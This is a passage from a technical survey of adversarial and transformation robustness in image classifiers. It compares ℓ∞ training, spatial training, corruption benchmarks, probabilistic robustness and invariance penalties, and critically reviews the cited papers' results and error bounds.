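The ℓ∞ attack barely affects x₀, because a change of 0.04 is small compared with 1. But a shift replaces x₀ with a weak feature, and among 48 weak features the attacker will almost certainly find one with the wrong sign. The second classifier ignores every position that x₀ can reach, so shifts cannot hurt it. However, it relies on thousands of features with means of 0.02, and the ℓ∞ attack changes each of those means to −0.02.

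Tramèr and Boneh prove that any classifier's average error rate under the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. No classifier can therefore do much better than one that always answers "+1", which has an average error of 1/2. Their proof applies to the worst shift for each input, whereas Kamath and colleagues' theorem applies to random rotations.

A classifier can't reliably find x₀ once it has moved, because x₀ is usually between 0 and 2 in size, and so are most of the weak features. If x₀ had a mean of ±10, a classifier could use whichever of the 49 values is furthest from zero and resist both attacks. The trade-off therefore depends on a robust feature becoming unrecognisable when it moves. In a photograph, a dog's ear usually still looks like an ear after moving three pixels to the left. Tramèr and Boneh warn that their data are much simpler than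 real images and do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice.

Restricting the type of classifier can also make invariance conflict with robustness. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) studies linear classifiers that are invariant to cyclic shifts. Such a classifier must give every pixel the same weight, so it can use only the average brightness. Suppose that each image has 1,024 pixels, and all are 0 except one, which is 1 in one class and −1 in the other. The pixel values add up to 1 or −1, so changing each pixel by slightly more than 1/1,024 is enough to flip the label. A non-linear classifier can instead add only the highest and lowest pixel values, which is also invariant to shifts and gives the correct label under any ℓ∞ change below 0.5. Singla and colleagues extend their result to some simple cases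 in which neural networks also have linear decision boundaries, but the result does not show that shift invariance itself requires a small margin.

### Training against both changes

These proofs don't show how much robustness a network must give up on real images. Tramèr and Boneh measured the reduction on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by training networks against ℓ∞ attacks and against rotations and shifts at the same time. Their "max" method trains on whichever altered version of each image has the higher loss, and their "avg" method trains on both. The "max" networks usually had 5% to 10% additional error compared with networks trained against a single attack.

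Rowe and colleagues tested a larger set of combinations, all based on TRADES. Under the *union* of two threat models, an attacker may make either an ℓ∞ change or a spatial one. Under their *composition*, the attacker may rotate and shift the image and then add a full-sized ℓ∞ change. The researchers trained one network against the union, one against the composition, and another, TRADES-All, with an ℓ∞, spatial or composed change chosen at random for each training image.

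The table gives the CIFAR-10 results with a penalty weight of 6. Adaptive AutoAttack (AAA) is newer than the AutoAttack ensemble. The grid contained 300 rotations and shifts. The composed attack ran AAA on the most harmful rotated and shifted version of each image.

| Training | Clean | Grid | PGD | AAA | Composed, with AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.68% | 25.94% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
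| Spatial only | 94.91% | 81.98% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| ℓ∞ only | 84.92% | 18.51% | 56.63% | 53.01% | 3.52% |
| Union | 84.72% | 77.39% | 54.77% | 50.66% | 14.25% |
| Composition | 82.77% | 68.01% | 44.47% | 39.84% | 19.40% |
| TRADES-All | 83.65% | 76.01% | 54.00% | 49.45% | 35.33% |

The ℓ∞-only network had lower grid accuracy than the standard one, as Kamath and colleagues would predict. But in the earlier CIFAR-10 grid test, ℓ∞ training gave a slight gain, so whether it raises or lowers grid accuracy seems to depend on the networks and the grid.

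Adding spatial changes to the training removed almost all of the deficit. Union training raised grid accuracy by 59 points, while lowering accuracy under AAA by only 2.4 points and clean accuracy by almost nothing. A network trained on a single objective still did best on that objective, so there is some trade-off, but it is much less severe on these images than in Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task.

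A network can resist each change separately and still fail when they are combined. The union network classified only 14.25% of images correctly under the composed attack, compared with about half under the ℓ∞ attack and three quarters under the spatial one. Tramèr and Boneh had proved something similar for linear classifiers on their artificial data. They showed that an attacker who splits a budget between the two changes, using for example 30% of the ℓ∞ limit and 70% of the spatial one, can do more damage than one who must choose a single change. Rowe and colleagues dropped the shared budget and proved that no linear classifier can then exceed 50% accuracy on similar data, although one can exceed 99% on clean inputs. This proof does not apply to deep networks. TRADES-All did much better than the other networks under the composed attack, and even beat the one trained only on composed changes.

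PGD alone would have been reasonably reliable for the CIFAR-10 networks, since it overstated their ℓ∞ accuracy by four or five points compared with AAA and ranked them in the same order. It was much less reliable for composed attacks on MNIST, where the union network kept 69.97% accuracy when the ℓ∞ part came from PGD and 44.52% when it came from AAA. These composed figures are upper bounds, because the rotation that does the most damage alone may not be the one that helps the ℓ∞ attack most.

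### Attempts to find a better balance

A network is Pareto-optimal if no other available network is better on one measure without being worse on another. *Can we have it all?* compares several ways of getting close to Pareto optimality. The table shows results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10, with random rotations of up to 180 degrees. The ℓ∞ accuracy was measured only against PGD, at ε = 8/255.

| Training | PGD | Clean | Rotated |
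|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations only | 0.00% | 85.00% | 83.78% |
| PGD only | 44.88% | 80.08% | 33.07% |
| PGD, then rotations | 0.00% | 85.46% | 83.99% |
| Rotations, then PGD | 45.80% | 81.03% | 33.19% |
| PGD on rotated images | 32.79% | 54.60% | 53.69% |
| Rotations, then CuSP | 37.16% | 66.58% | 63.04% |

Training for rotation robustness and ℓ∞ robustness in sequence does not work, because the second stage erases what the network learned in the first. PGD training on rotated images gives some robustness of both kinds, but clean accuracy is 25 points lower than with PGD training alone. This drop can also explain the lower accuracy under PGD attack. Of the images the network classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 60% correctly under attack, compared with 56% for the network trained without rotations. With TRADES instead of PGD training, however, adding rotations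 reduced this share from 59% to 48%.

CuSP, the method Kamath and colleagues propose, makes the task harder in stages. Each time the learning rate drops, CuSP increases both the range of rotations, for example from 120 to 150 and then 180 degrees, and ε, for example from 2/255 to 4/255 and then 8/255. In the table, CuSP beats PGD on rotated images by 4 to 12 points on all three measures. So part of the apparent trade-off came from the training procedure, not from any limit on what the network can represent. Most of the gain in clean and rotated accuracy seems to come from the gradual increase in ε. Keeping ε at 8/255 and increasing only the angles gave 58.08% clean and 55.54% rotated accuracy, while using all angles from the start and increasing only ε gave 62.17% and 61.07%.

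CuSP is still behind the specialised networks by about 9 points under PGD and 21 on rotated images. Nobody knows how much of that gap a larger network or better training could close. With a ResNet-18, CuSP improved on both measures, reaching 38.48% under PGD and 70.15% on rotated images.

Sun, Li and Lin (2021), in *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, found that the conflict does not extend to every kind of spatial change. They trained networks with increasing numbers of PGD steps on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 object categories. They then attacked the networks with rotations and shifts, and with flow-based changes, which distort the image locally by moving each pixel by its own small displacement. Networks trained with more PGD steps were more accurate under the flow-based attack but tended to be less accurate under rotations and shifts. They searched for harmful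 rotations with gradients, a method the grid test showed to be unreliable, so this decline may partly reflect how well the search worked.

The paper that proposes Pareto Adversarial Training attributes the difference to which parts of an image the networks rely on. Maps of the pixels that most affect the output suggest that PGD-trained networks depend on a few pixels along an object's outline, while networks trained on rotations use information from all over the image. Pareto Adversarial Training adds a term for how the losses on clean and attacked images interact, and produces a range of networks with different balances between those losses. Choosing among the networks still requires deciding how much accuracy under one kind of change to give up for accuracy under another.

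## Image corruptions and random noise as average-case tests

Average-case tests measure accuracy under image changes that are fixed in advance or drawn at random, such as fog, camera noise and heavy file compression. These changes can cause mistakes, but nobody picks them to fool a particular network. PGD and grid search, in contrast, look for the most harmful change to each image.

### Corruption types and severities

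*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known set of corrupted photographs. It has 15 types of corruption: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 altered versions. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent set for CIFAR-10.

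The original score for each corruption type is the sum of a network's error rates at the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012. If the network's error rates are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, they add up to 250%, and if AlexNet's add up to 400%, the score is 62.5%. The mean corruption error is the average of these scores over all 15 types. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

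Other studies divide accuracy on corrupted images by clean accuracy, which can favour the less accurate network. For example, a network with 80% clean and 48% corrupted accuracy scores 0.60, while one with 60% clean and 39% corrupted accuracy scores 0.65 despite misclassifying more of the corrupted images.

Many corruptions lie far outside the ℓ∞ ball. For example, halving the contrast around a mid-grey of 0.5 moves a pixel value from 0.9 to 0.7, more than six times the usual limit of 8/255. ℓ∞ training gives no guarantee against such changes, and its effect depends on the type of corruption. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found that adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both helped against corruptions that mainly alter fine detail, such as noise. Both lowered accuracy under fog and reduced contrast,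 which mainly alter broad areas of the image. They attribute this to both kinds of training making a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns, which fog and low contrast disturb. A mean over all 15 corruption types can hide these opposite effects.

### The probability of a correct answer

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, introduced PRBench, a benchmark for random changes inside the ball. (They are not the team that developed TRADES.) The probabilistic robustness of a network f on an image x with correct label y is

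PR(x) = P( f(x + δ) = y ), with δ drawn at random from the ball.

In the main tests, each pixel change is equally likely to take any value between −ε and ε. PRBench estimates PR(x) from 100 draws per image. It then reports the average PR(x) over the test images and the share of images for which PR(x) is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is a tolerance such as 1%.

Suppose a classifier makes mistakes on 0.1% of the ball around every image. Its probabilistic robustness is 99.9%, but its true robust accuracy is 0%, because every ball contains a mistake. A test that draws 100 random points from each ball would find no mistake on about 90% of the images, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.90.

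A gap this large can easily arise when an image has thousands of pixel values. For example, a linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images might have 3,072 weights, each 1 or −1. If each pixel value can change by up to ε, the most damaging change moves every value by ε in the harmful direction and lowers the score by 3,072ε. Uniform random changes within the same limit mostly cancel out, and the standard deviation of their effect on the score is only ε√(3,072/3), or 32ε. If an image's score is 160ε above the decision threshold, noise has to lower it by five standard deviations to change the label, which happens about three times in ten million draws. An attacker can change the label by moving each value by about a twentieth of ε.

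### Adversarial training against noise training

PRBench covers 222 models trained with 13 methods on seven datasets. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where every method except standard training used a limit of 8/255, or about 0.03. The simplest noise-training method adds one random change to each training image. CVaR (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) draws 20 changes and concentrates on those with the highest losses. AT-PR runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of mistakes.

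Zhang and colleagues average PR(x) only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise. The last two columns show that average multiplied by clean accuracy, which is the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both before and after the noise is added.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Noise 0.03, correct images | Noise 0.12, correct images | Noise 0.03, all images | Noise 0.12, all images |
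|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.00% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.00% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | n/a | 99.41% | 85.32% | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.00% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 99.55% | 94.55% | 83.0% | 78.8% |
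| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

On correctly classified images, PGD and TRADES beat all the methods that train only on random noise, and their lead grows with the noise. PGD training beats Gaussian-noise training even when the test noise is Gaussian, by 91.54% to 70.46% at a limit of 0.12. Zhang and colleagues conclude from results like these that adversarial training usually provides probabilistic robustness "for free". They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it.

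The last two columns show that, at a limit of 0.03, even the network with standard training gets about nine percentage points more of all images right than the PGD network does. These columns leave out wrong answers that noise turns into right ones. But noise would have to correct about 60% of the PGD network's original mistakes for it to match the network trained on uniform noise, which seems very unlikely. At 0.12, PGD training is far ahead of standard training and about level with Gaussian-noise training. On a 50-class subset of ImageNet, however, the standard network is still ahead at 0.12, getting about 70% of all images right compared with 59% for the PGD network.

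Zhang and colleagues leave out misclassified images on the grounds that a network that keeps a wrong answer is not robust in any useful sense. They quote another paper's view that the robustness of such an image should be 0. But PR(x), as they define it, counts correct answers rather than unchanged ones, so a consistently misclassified image already scores 0, and leaving it out raises the average.

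PRBench's overfitting figures seem to use all images. For the PGD network at 0.03, PRBench reports probabilistic robustness 11.4 points higher on the training images than on the test images. A gap that large is impossible if the test score is 99.63%, but possible if it is about 83.5%. The corresponding gap for uniform-noise training is 4.83 points.

Even on correctly classified images, PGD training can score lower than other training methods. For a ResNet-18 on SVHN at a limit of 0.12, Gaussian-noise training scored 96.33% under Gaussian noise and PGD training scored 95.51%. On MNIST, where the largest limit was 0.45, the PGD network scored 90.42% under Gaussian noise, below both standard training (92.47%) and Gaussian-noise training (99.48%).

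The two kinds of score can also rank the same networks in opposite orders. AT-PR has the highest score under uniform noise at all four limits tested, but the lowest accuracy under AutoAttack of the seven networks trained on PGD-style adversarial examples. It takes 160 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 30 for PGD and 3 for uniform noise. Uniform-noise training does better than CVaR under random noise, but keeps 0.05% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 33.45% for CVaR. CVaR's PGD score is itself misleading, because AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of both networks to zero.

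### Comparisons of many classifiers

Larger comparisons include networks that differ in much more than their robust training. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) measured 326 ImageNet classifiers in nine ways, including accuracy, class balance and reliance on an object's shape. Their corruption score is mean accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy. Their attack score is the geometric mean of accuracy under FGSM and PGD, also divided by clean accuracy. Across all 326 networks, they found no statistically significant correlation between the two scores.

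Most of these networks were not adversarially trained, so the lack of correlation is only weak evidence about robust training. Matched comparisons are more informative, so each row below compares the same or nearly the same architectures before and after one change in training.

| Change in training | Pairs | Attack score | Corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.12 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.62 |
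| Larger labelled dataset (transformers) | 16 | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.69 → 0.75 |
| Added unlabelled images | 13 | 0.13 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.45 |
| Self-supervised start, then fine-tuning | 25 | 0.16 → 0.24 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| "A1" recipe, 600 passes through the data | 19 | 0.12 → 0.47 | 0.50 → 0.06 |

Adversarial training more than quadrupled the attack score, while the corruption score fell slightly, possibly by chance. Clean accuracy also fell, from 82% to 74%. Multiplying average clean accuracy by the average corruption score gives roughly 54% accuracy on corrupted images for the standard networks and 46% for the adversarially trained ones. The relative score therefore leaves out most of this loss, as the PRBench score does.

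In four of the five rows, the two scores move in opposite directions. The most extreme case is the A1 recipe, which combines modern training techniques with a long training time. It is also the only one in which both changes are significant at the 5% level. Hesse and colleagues suspect that it moves the decision boundaries away from the images but fits the network too closely to its training distribution. A1's attack score of 0.47 is surprisingly high without adversarial training and could be a sign of gradient masking, although the researchers report very similar conclusions with AutoAttack for the study as a whole. Its corruption score of 0.06 is surprisingly low and means that the networks failed on nearly all corrupted images they could otherwise have classified.

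In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, under six groups of image changes, including random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness, overlaid patterned masks, the ImageNet-C corruptions, and artistic renditions of the objects. They call these changes attacks and report an "attack success rate", the share of initially correct images that a model gets wrong after the change. But they used no gradient attacks, so the results belong with the average-case tests despite the paper's title.

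The failure rate fell slowly as the number of training images grew:

failure rate (%) = 55.53 − 3.16 · log₁₀(number of training images)

In this formula, training on ten times as many images is associated with a failure rate 3.16 points lower. But larger models usually train on more data, and when Zimmerli and colleagues added model size to the formula, the reduction associated with ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters was associated with a reduction of 12.53 points. The formula describes existing models rather than an experiment that varied one factor at a time, so it can't establish what caused the improvement. The most robust model, the largest DINOv2, was trained on 142 million carefully selected images and failed on 10.3% of the test images. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data did almost as well.

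They also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on photographs with patterned masks. The networks generalised to masks of other shapes and sizes, but not to masks in new colours. Training on a corruption can therefore produce a narrower invariance than the test's name suggests, as happened with the filling at the edges of rotated images.

### Certificates for colour, style, texture and background

Corruption tests use a limited number of altered images. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, a June 2026 preprint by Yang, Montague and colleagues, instead calculates exactly where a model's answer changes as meaning varies continuously. The method works on CLIP, a model that turns images and text into vectors of length 1 in the same space. CLIP gives an image the label whose text vector is most similar to the image's vector.

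Two descriptions, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza", specify the change. Their text vectors span a plane. The method splits the image's vector into a part in this plane and a remainder, then rotates the part in the plane towards the second description while keeping the remainder fixed. At angle φ, the difference in similarity between any two labels is

m(φ) = A cos φ + B sin φ + C,

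where A, B and C depend on the image and the labels. Solving m(φ) = 0 gives every angle at which the answer could change. In one example, the answer stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the way to "triangular" and then becomes "samosa". The same calculation thus gives an average-case score of 77%, if every point on the way is equally likely, and a worst-case failure.

The certificate covers vectors on a calculated path, but the vector of a real picture, such as one of triangular gyoza, may lie some distance from that path. Yang and colleagues therefore allow for a distance δ and certify only the angles at which the top label leads by a large enough margin. On an ImageNet subset with changes of colour, style, texture and background, the predicted label stayed the same at almost all sampled points near the certified parts of the path. As δ grew, the method could certify less of the path.

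They chose δ without estimating how large the mismatch is for real images. In a separate comparison with photographs of aircraft from different viewpoints, the predicted share of the path with an unchanged answer was off by 26.8 percentage points on average. Like the certificates for randomised smoothing, these guarantees show only that the answer stays constant, even though the correct label might change, for example if a dumpling becomes triangular enough to be better labelled "samosa".

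### Ordinary use and deliberate search

The argument for average-case scores is that many applications only need to keep the risk of a mistake below an acceptable level. Zhang and colleagues consider this goal more realistic than ruling out every adversarial example. For a program that sorts holiday photographs, a tiny region of misclassified inputs hardly matters if no ordinary photograph falls into it, but losing 11 points of clean accuracy affects every user.

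This argument depends on using the right distribution of changes. Independent noise in every pixel resembles some camera noise, but not fog, a dirty lens or a tilted camera. A probability of 99% over the ball doesn't measure robustness to such changes. ImageNet-C is the better guide to them, although it weights its 15 corruption types equally, which doesn't match how often they occur in any particular place.

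Worst-case scores matter when somebody is looking for mistakes. Zimmerli and colleagues give the example of content moderation, where people alter a harmful image until it passes an automated filter but other people can still recognise it. If the classifier is wrong on 0.1% of the ball, a person who tries 1,000 random changes has a 63% chance of finding a mistake, and an attacker with access to gradients may need only a few steps. An average over random changes cannot measure this risk, because the attacker needs only one mistake and can reuse it.

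A network's true robust accuracy is also a lower bound on its accuracy under random noise of any distribution, as long as the noise stays inside the ball. For the PGD network in PRBench, which kept 46.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, a lower bound of 46% would be correct but very loose, since the network classified at least 83.5% of images correctly under uniform noise with nearly the same limit.

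## A nearest-neighbour test of invariance in the model's outputs

Accuracy under rotation, fog or noise depends only on the labels a network predicts, not on how similar the underlying outputs are. *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed a test that checks whether the outputs for altered copies of one image are closer to each other than to the outputs for other images of the same class.

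### Scoring each copy by its neighbours

The test uses a set of t transformations, which normally includes leaving the image unchanged, and deals with one class at a time:

1. Apply all t transformations to every test image of the class, so that n images become n × t copies.
2. Run each copy through the network and record its output f(x), the list of label probabilities.
3. For each copy, find the t copies with the closest outputs. The distance between two outputs is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries (the ℓ1 distance).
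4. Score the copy by the share of these t neighbours that come from the same original image.

The final score is the average over the copies and then over the classes.

Suppose t = 3, the class has two images, A and B, and the network's output is a single number. The network maps A's copies to 0, 1 and 5, and B's copies to 4, 6 and 9. Each copy counts as its own nearest neighbour.

| Copy | Three nearest outputs | Share from the same image |
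|---|---|---|
| A, at 0 | 0, 1, 4 | 2/3 |
| A, at 1 | 1, 0, 4 | 2/3 |
| A, at 5 | 5, 4, 6 | 1/3 |
| B, at 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 2/3 |
| B, at 6 | 6, 5, 4 | 2/3 |
| B, at 9 | 9, 6, 5 | 2/3 |

The average is 11/18, or 0.61. If the network gives the correct label to every output below 10, it classifies all six copies correctly, so its worst-case transformation accuracy is 100%.

The score normally can't fall below 1/t, because each copy is at distance zero from itself and so counts as one of its own t nearest neighbours. This minimum is 20% for five transformations and 16.7% for six.

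The paper is unclear on two details. A copy seems to count as one of its own neighbours, because the score could otherwise never exceed (t − 1)/t and Wang and colleagues report scores of 100%, but the paper describes the neighbours as "other samples". Wang and colleagues also score every copy in the text, but only the unaltered images in the formal algorithm. If the unaltered images in the example were at 5 and 4, the algorithm would give 0.50 instead of 0.61.

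The appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, gives scores to four decimals. The scores with five transformations are all multiples of 1/2,500, and those with six are multiples of 1/3,000, cut off after the fourth decimal. Both patterns fit a test that scored 500 unaltered images, presumably 50 from each of the ten classes.

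The number of images matters because it determines the score that a network would get by chance. If a network scattered its outputs at random, the expected score would be

(1 + (t − 1)²/(nt − 1)) / t.

With 50 images per class, the chance level is 21.3% for five transformations and 18.1% for six. With the two images in the example, it is 60%, so the score of 0.61 is barely better than chance.

### Six penalties on three kinds of change

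Wang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They used three sets of transformations:

- **Texture:** the original image and four versions with progressively more fine detail filtered out.
- **Rotation:** 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees clockwise.
- **Contrast:** the original image, versions with all pixel values halved or quartered, and the same three versions of its negative, in which each pixel value x becomes 1 − x.

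The networks were trained only on the original images and one extreme version: the strongest filter, the 60-degree rotation or the full-strength negative. The other versions appeared only at test time.

The baseline networks trained on unaltered images alone. Others trained on both the unaltered and altered versions of each image, some with no other change and some with a penalty for differences between the two versions' logits. Wang and colleagues call such a penalty alignment regularization. They compared six penalties, based on the ℓ1 distance, the squared ℓ2 distance, cosine similarity, the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance and a discriminator. The Wasserstein distance is the least total movement needed to turn one batch of outputs into another. The discriminator is a small extra network trained to detect from the outputs which images are altered, while the classifier is trained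 to prevent it from doing so.

They tried eight weights for each penalty, kept the one with the highest worst-case transformation accuracy, and averaged the results over three random seeds. They call this accuracy "robustness", but it covers only the five or six versions in each set and involves no ℓ∞ attack. Each table cell shows worst-case transformation accuracy, then the invariance score, both in per cent.

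| Training | MNIST texture | MNIST rotation | MNIST contrast | CIFAR-10 texture | CIFAR-10 rotation | CIFAR-10 contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 98.3 / 92.4 | 28.9 / 20.6 | 26.0 / 20.7 | 38.3 / 44.7 | 15.3 / 47.3 | 54.5 / 53.1 |
| Augmentation only | 99.0 / 99.2 | 93.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 37.5 | 76.5 / 94.1 | 49.0 / 54.6 | 77.7 / 67.5 |
| ℓ1 | 99.0 / 100 | 95.2 / 66.0 | 96.8 / 41.4 | 79.1 / 100 | 50.7 / 40.7 | 83.1 / 69.8 |
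| Squared ℓ2 | 99.0 / 100 | 95.1 / 65.4 | 97.4 / 41.3 | 79.4 / 100 | 51.1 / 55.2 | 83.4 / 71.3 |
| Cosine | 99.1 / 99.0 | 93.5 / 29.1 | 97.9 / 26.3 | 76.8 / 94.2 | 47.0 / 55.7 | 80.7 / 53.6 |
| KL | 68.7 / 76.0 | 94.5 / 71.9 | 88.4 / 40.3 | 75.6 / 96.7 | 46.6 / 55.5 | 79.5 / 73.0 |
| Wasserstein | 98.4 / 60.7 | 92.3 / 48.7 | 87.2 / 28.4 | 76.8 / 93.4 | 49.4 / 55.7 | 82.8 / 74.6 |
| Discriminator | 98.8 / 35.0 | 93.2 / 39.3 | 97.7 / 20.0 | 77.3 / 95.4 | 47.7 / 54.5 | 80.8 / 66.6 |

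On MNIST contrast, the discriminator network classified 97.7% of the digits correctly in all six versions, but its invariance score was only 20.0%. On average, 1.2 of an image's six nearest neighbours came from the same original, and one of those was the image itself. The baseline network had almost the same invariance score, but its worst-case accuracy was 26.0%.

The score may be low because the discriminator compares the outputs for altered and unaltered images as two groups, which can overlap completely even if the output for each digit's negative is far from the output for the digit itself. The Wasserstein penalty also compares groups, and both methods scored far below the baseline on MNIST texture. On CIFAR-10, however, they did about as well as the penalties that compare each image with its own altered copy.

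The two measures can move in opposite directions. On CIFAR-10 rotation, the ℓ1 penalty raised worst-case accuracy from 15.3% to 50.7%, while the invariance score fell from 47.3% to 40.7%. The scores varied by little more than a point between seeds, so the fall is probably not due to chance, but it may depend on the training setup. In Wang and colleagues' 2020 version, where the baseline had 70.1% clean accuracy instead of 88.5%, the same penalty raised the score from 50.2% to 62.5%.

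They chose each penalty's weight to maximize worst-case accuracy, and the table shows invariance only at that weight. Some penalties might score higher on invariance with a different weight.

### The squared ℓ2 penalty

Wang and colleagues recommend the squared ℓ2 distance between logits, which Yang and colleagues had already used for rotations and shifts. With z and z′ for the logits of an image x and its altered copy x′, the training loss is essentially

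L(f(x), y) + L(f(x′), y) + λ · Σ (zᵢ − zᵢ′)²

where the sum runs over the labels. If two logits differ by 3 and 1, the penalty is 9 + 1 = 10, and its gradient is three times as large for the first as for the second. The ℓ1 penalty would be 4, with equally large gradients for both. Its gradient also stays the same size however small the difference becomes and is undefined at zero, which Wang and colleagues think makes training harder.

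The squared ℓ2 penalty has only a small advantage over the ℓ1 penalty. Their worst-case accuracies are within 0.6 points of each other on all six tests, and their invariance scores clearly differ only on CIFAR-10 rotation. Both penalties can also lower clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 texture, clean accuracy was 88.5% for the baseline, 86.3% with augmentation alone and 82.0% with the squared ℓ2 penalty.

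There are two ways to choose the altered copy. Vertex augmentation always uses the same extreme transformation, such as the 60-degree rotation. Worst-case augmentation tries every transformation in the set at each step and uses the one with the highest loss. Wang and colleagues compared them in the 2020 version. Each cell again shows worst-case accuracy, then the invariance score.

| Augmentation | MNIST rotation | MNIST contrast | CIFAR-10 rotation | CIFAR-10 contrast |
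|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertex | 93.6 / 58.3 | 95.4 / 37.5 | 44.0 / 61.7 | 63.7 / 44.1 |
| Vertex, with penalty | 95.3 / 65.4 | 97.4 / 41.3 | 51.7 / 85.2 | 63.3 / 53.5 |
| Worst-case | 94.0 / 64.3 | 80.8 / 37.8 | 60.1 / 91.7 | 67.1 / 47.9 |
| Worst-case, with penalty | 98.8 / 92.9 | 98.9 / 88.9 | 64.9 / 92.4 | 63.3 / 37.4 |

Worst-case augmentation with the penalty did best on three of the four tests. Part of its lead over vertex augmentation comes from training on every transformation in the test set instead of just two. On CIFAR-10 contrast, it had the lowest invariance score of the four. Wang and colleagues found that the search there kept choosing the quarter-strength images, which are hard to recognise, and picked the half-strength ones only 10% to 15% as often. They suggest that the network therefore neglected the other versions. (A second table in the appendix gives 68.7% instead of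 63.3% for the worst-case accuracy of vertex augmentation with the penalty on this test.)

### An error bound with demanding assumptions

To support distance penalties, Wang and colleagues derive an upper bound on a network's worst-case transformation error on new images. With probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-case error ≤ training error + Σ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ′)‖₁ + φ.

The training error is the share of unaltered training images that the network misclassifies, and xᵢ′ is the most harmful version of training image i. The term φ shrinks as the number of training images, n, grows. For example, if the network can take one of |Θ| possible forms, then φ = √((log |Θ| + log(1/δ)) / 2n).

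The bound assumes, among other things, that the output for each image is closer to the output for its own altered copy than to the output for any other image's altered copy. The invariance test measures nearly the same property. In the 2020 version, Wang and colleagues checked the assumption on 1,000 MNIST digits rotated by 60 degrees. It held for 0.5% of the digits with standard training, 15.2% with plain augmentation, and 99.9% with worst-case augmentation and a penalty. The bound therefore applies only to networks that are already highly invariant, so it can't explain how the penalty makes them invariant.

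Another assumption is that the altered images that are worst for the training set are also the worst for new data. Wang and colleagues concede that this assumption looks very strong, but think the success of adversarial training suggests it is less demanding in practice.

The proof also converts classification errors into cross-entropy by assuming that whenever a transformation changes the prediction, the probability of the correct label falls by a factor of at least e (about 2.72). With two labels, a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 changes the prediction but is too small to meet this condition. With a standard network, the condition held for more than 74% of images.

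The same step also requires the correct label to have a probability of at least 1 under every transformation. The proof needs this because the slope of −log p has size 1/p, which exceeds 1 when p is below 1. Taken literally, the condition means that the network never misclassifies any version of the training images, so there would be no errors to bound.

Even if all the assumptions held, the bound could be uninformative because its middle term sums the distances over the training set. With 50,000 images and an average distance of 0.001, that term equals 50, but an error rate can't exceed 1. Wang and colleagues probably meant an average. As written, the bound explains why they considered distance penalties but doesn't guarantee anything about a real network.

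### Tests beyond the training transformations

The later experiments compare the two recommended methods with more specialised ones. Neither version of the paper includes an ℓ∞ attack or an invariance score for a network with ℓ∞ adversarial training. Wang and colleagues describe worst-case augmentation as closely connected to adversarial training, but their search covers five or six fixed transformations rather than a ball of perturbations.

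For rotation, they trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with clockwise rotations of up to 60 degrees and tested it on rotations of up to 60 degrees in both directions. Worst-case augmentation with the penalty raised average accuracy from 45.4% to 71.1%. The detailed results in the 2020 version show that most of this invariance was to clockwise rotations, with accuracy of 88.7% at 45 degrees clockwise and 42.5% at 45 degrees anticlockwise.

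On ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error fell from 80.6% for the standard network to 64.6%, slightly below the 64.9% of the best specialised method in the comparison. It isn't clear how much the penalty contributed. In the main text of the 2020 version, 64.6% is the result for worst-case augmentation with the penalty. In the appendix, it is the result for worst-case augmentation without the penalty, and the penalised network's error is 73.9%. The 2022 version keeps the main text's attribution without mentioning the discrepancy.

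### What else affects the invariance score

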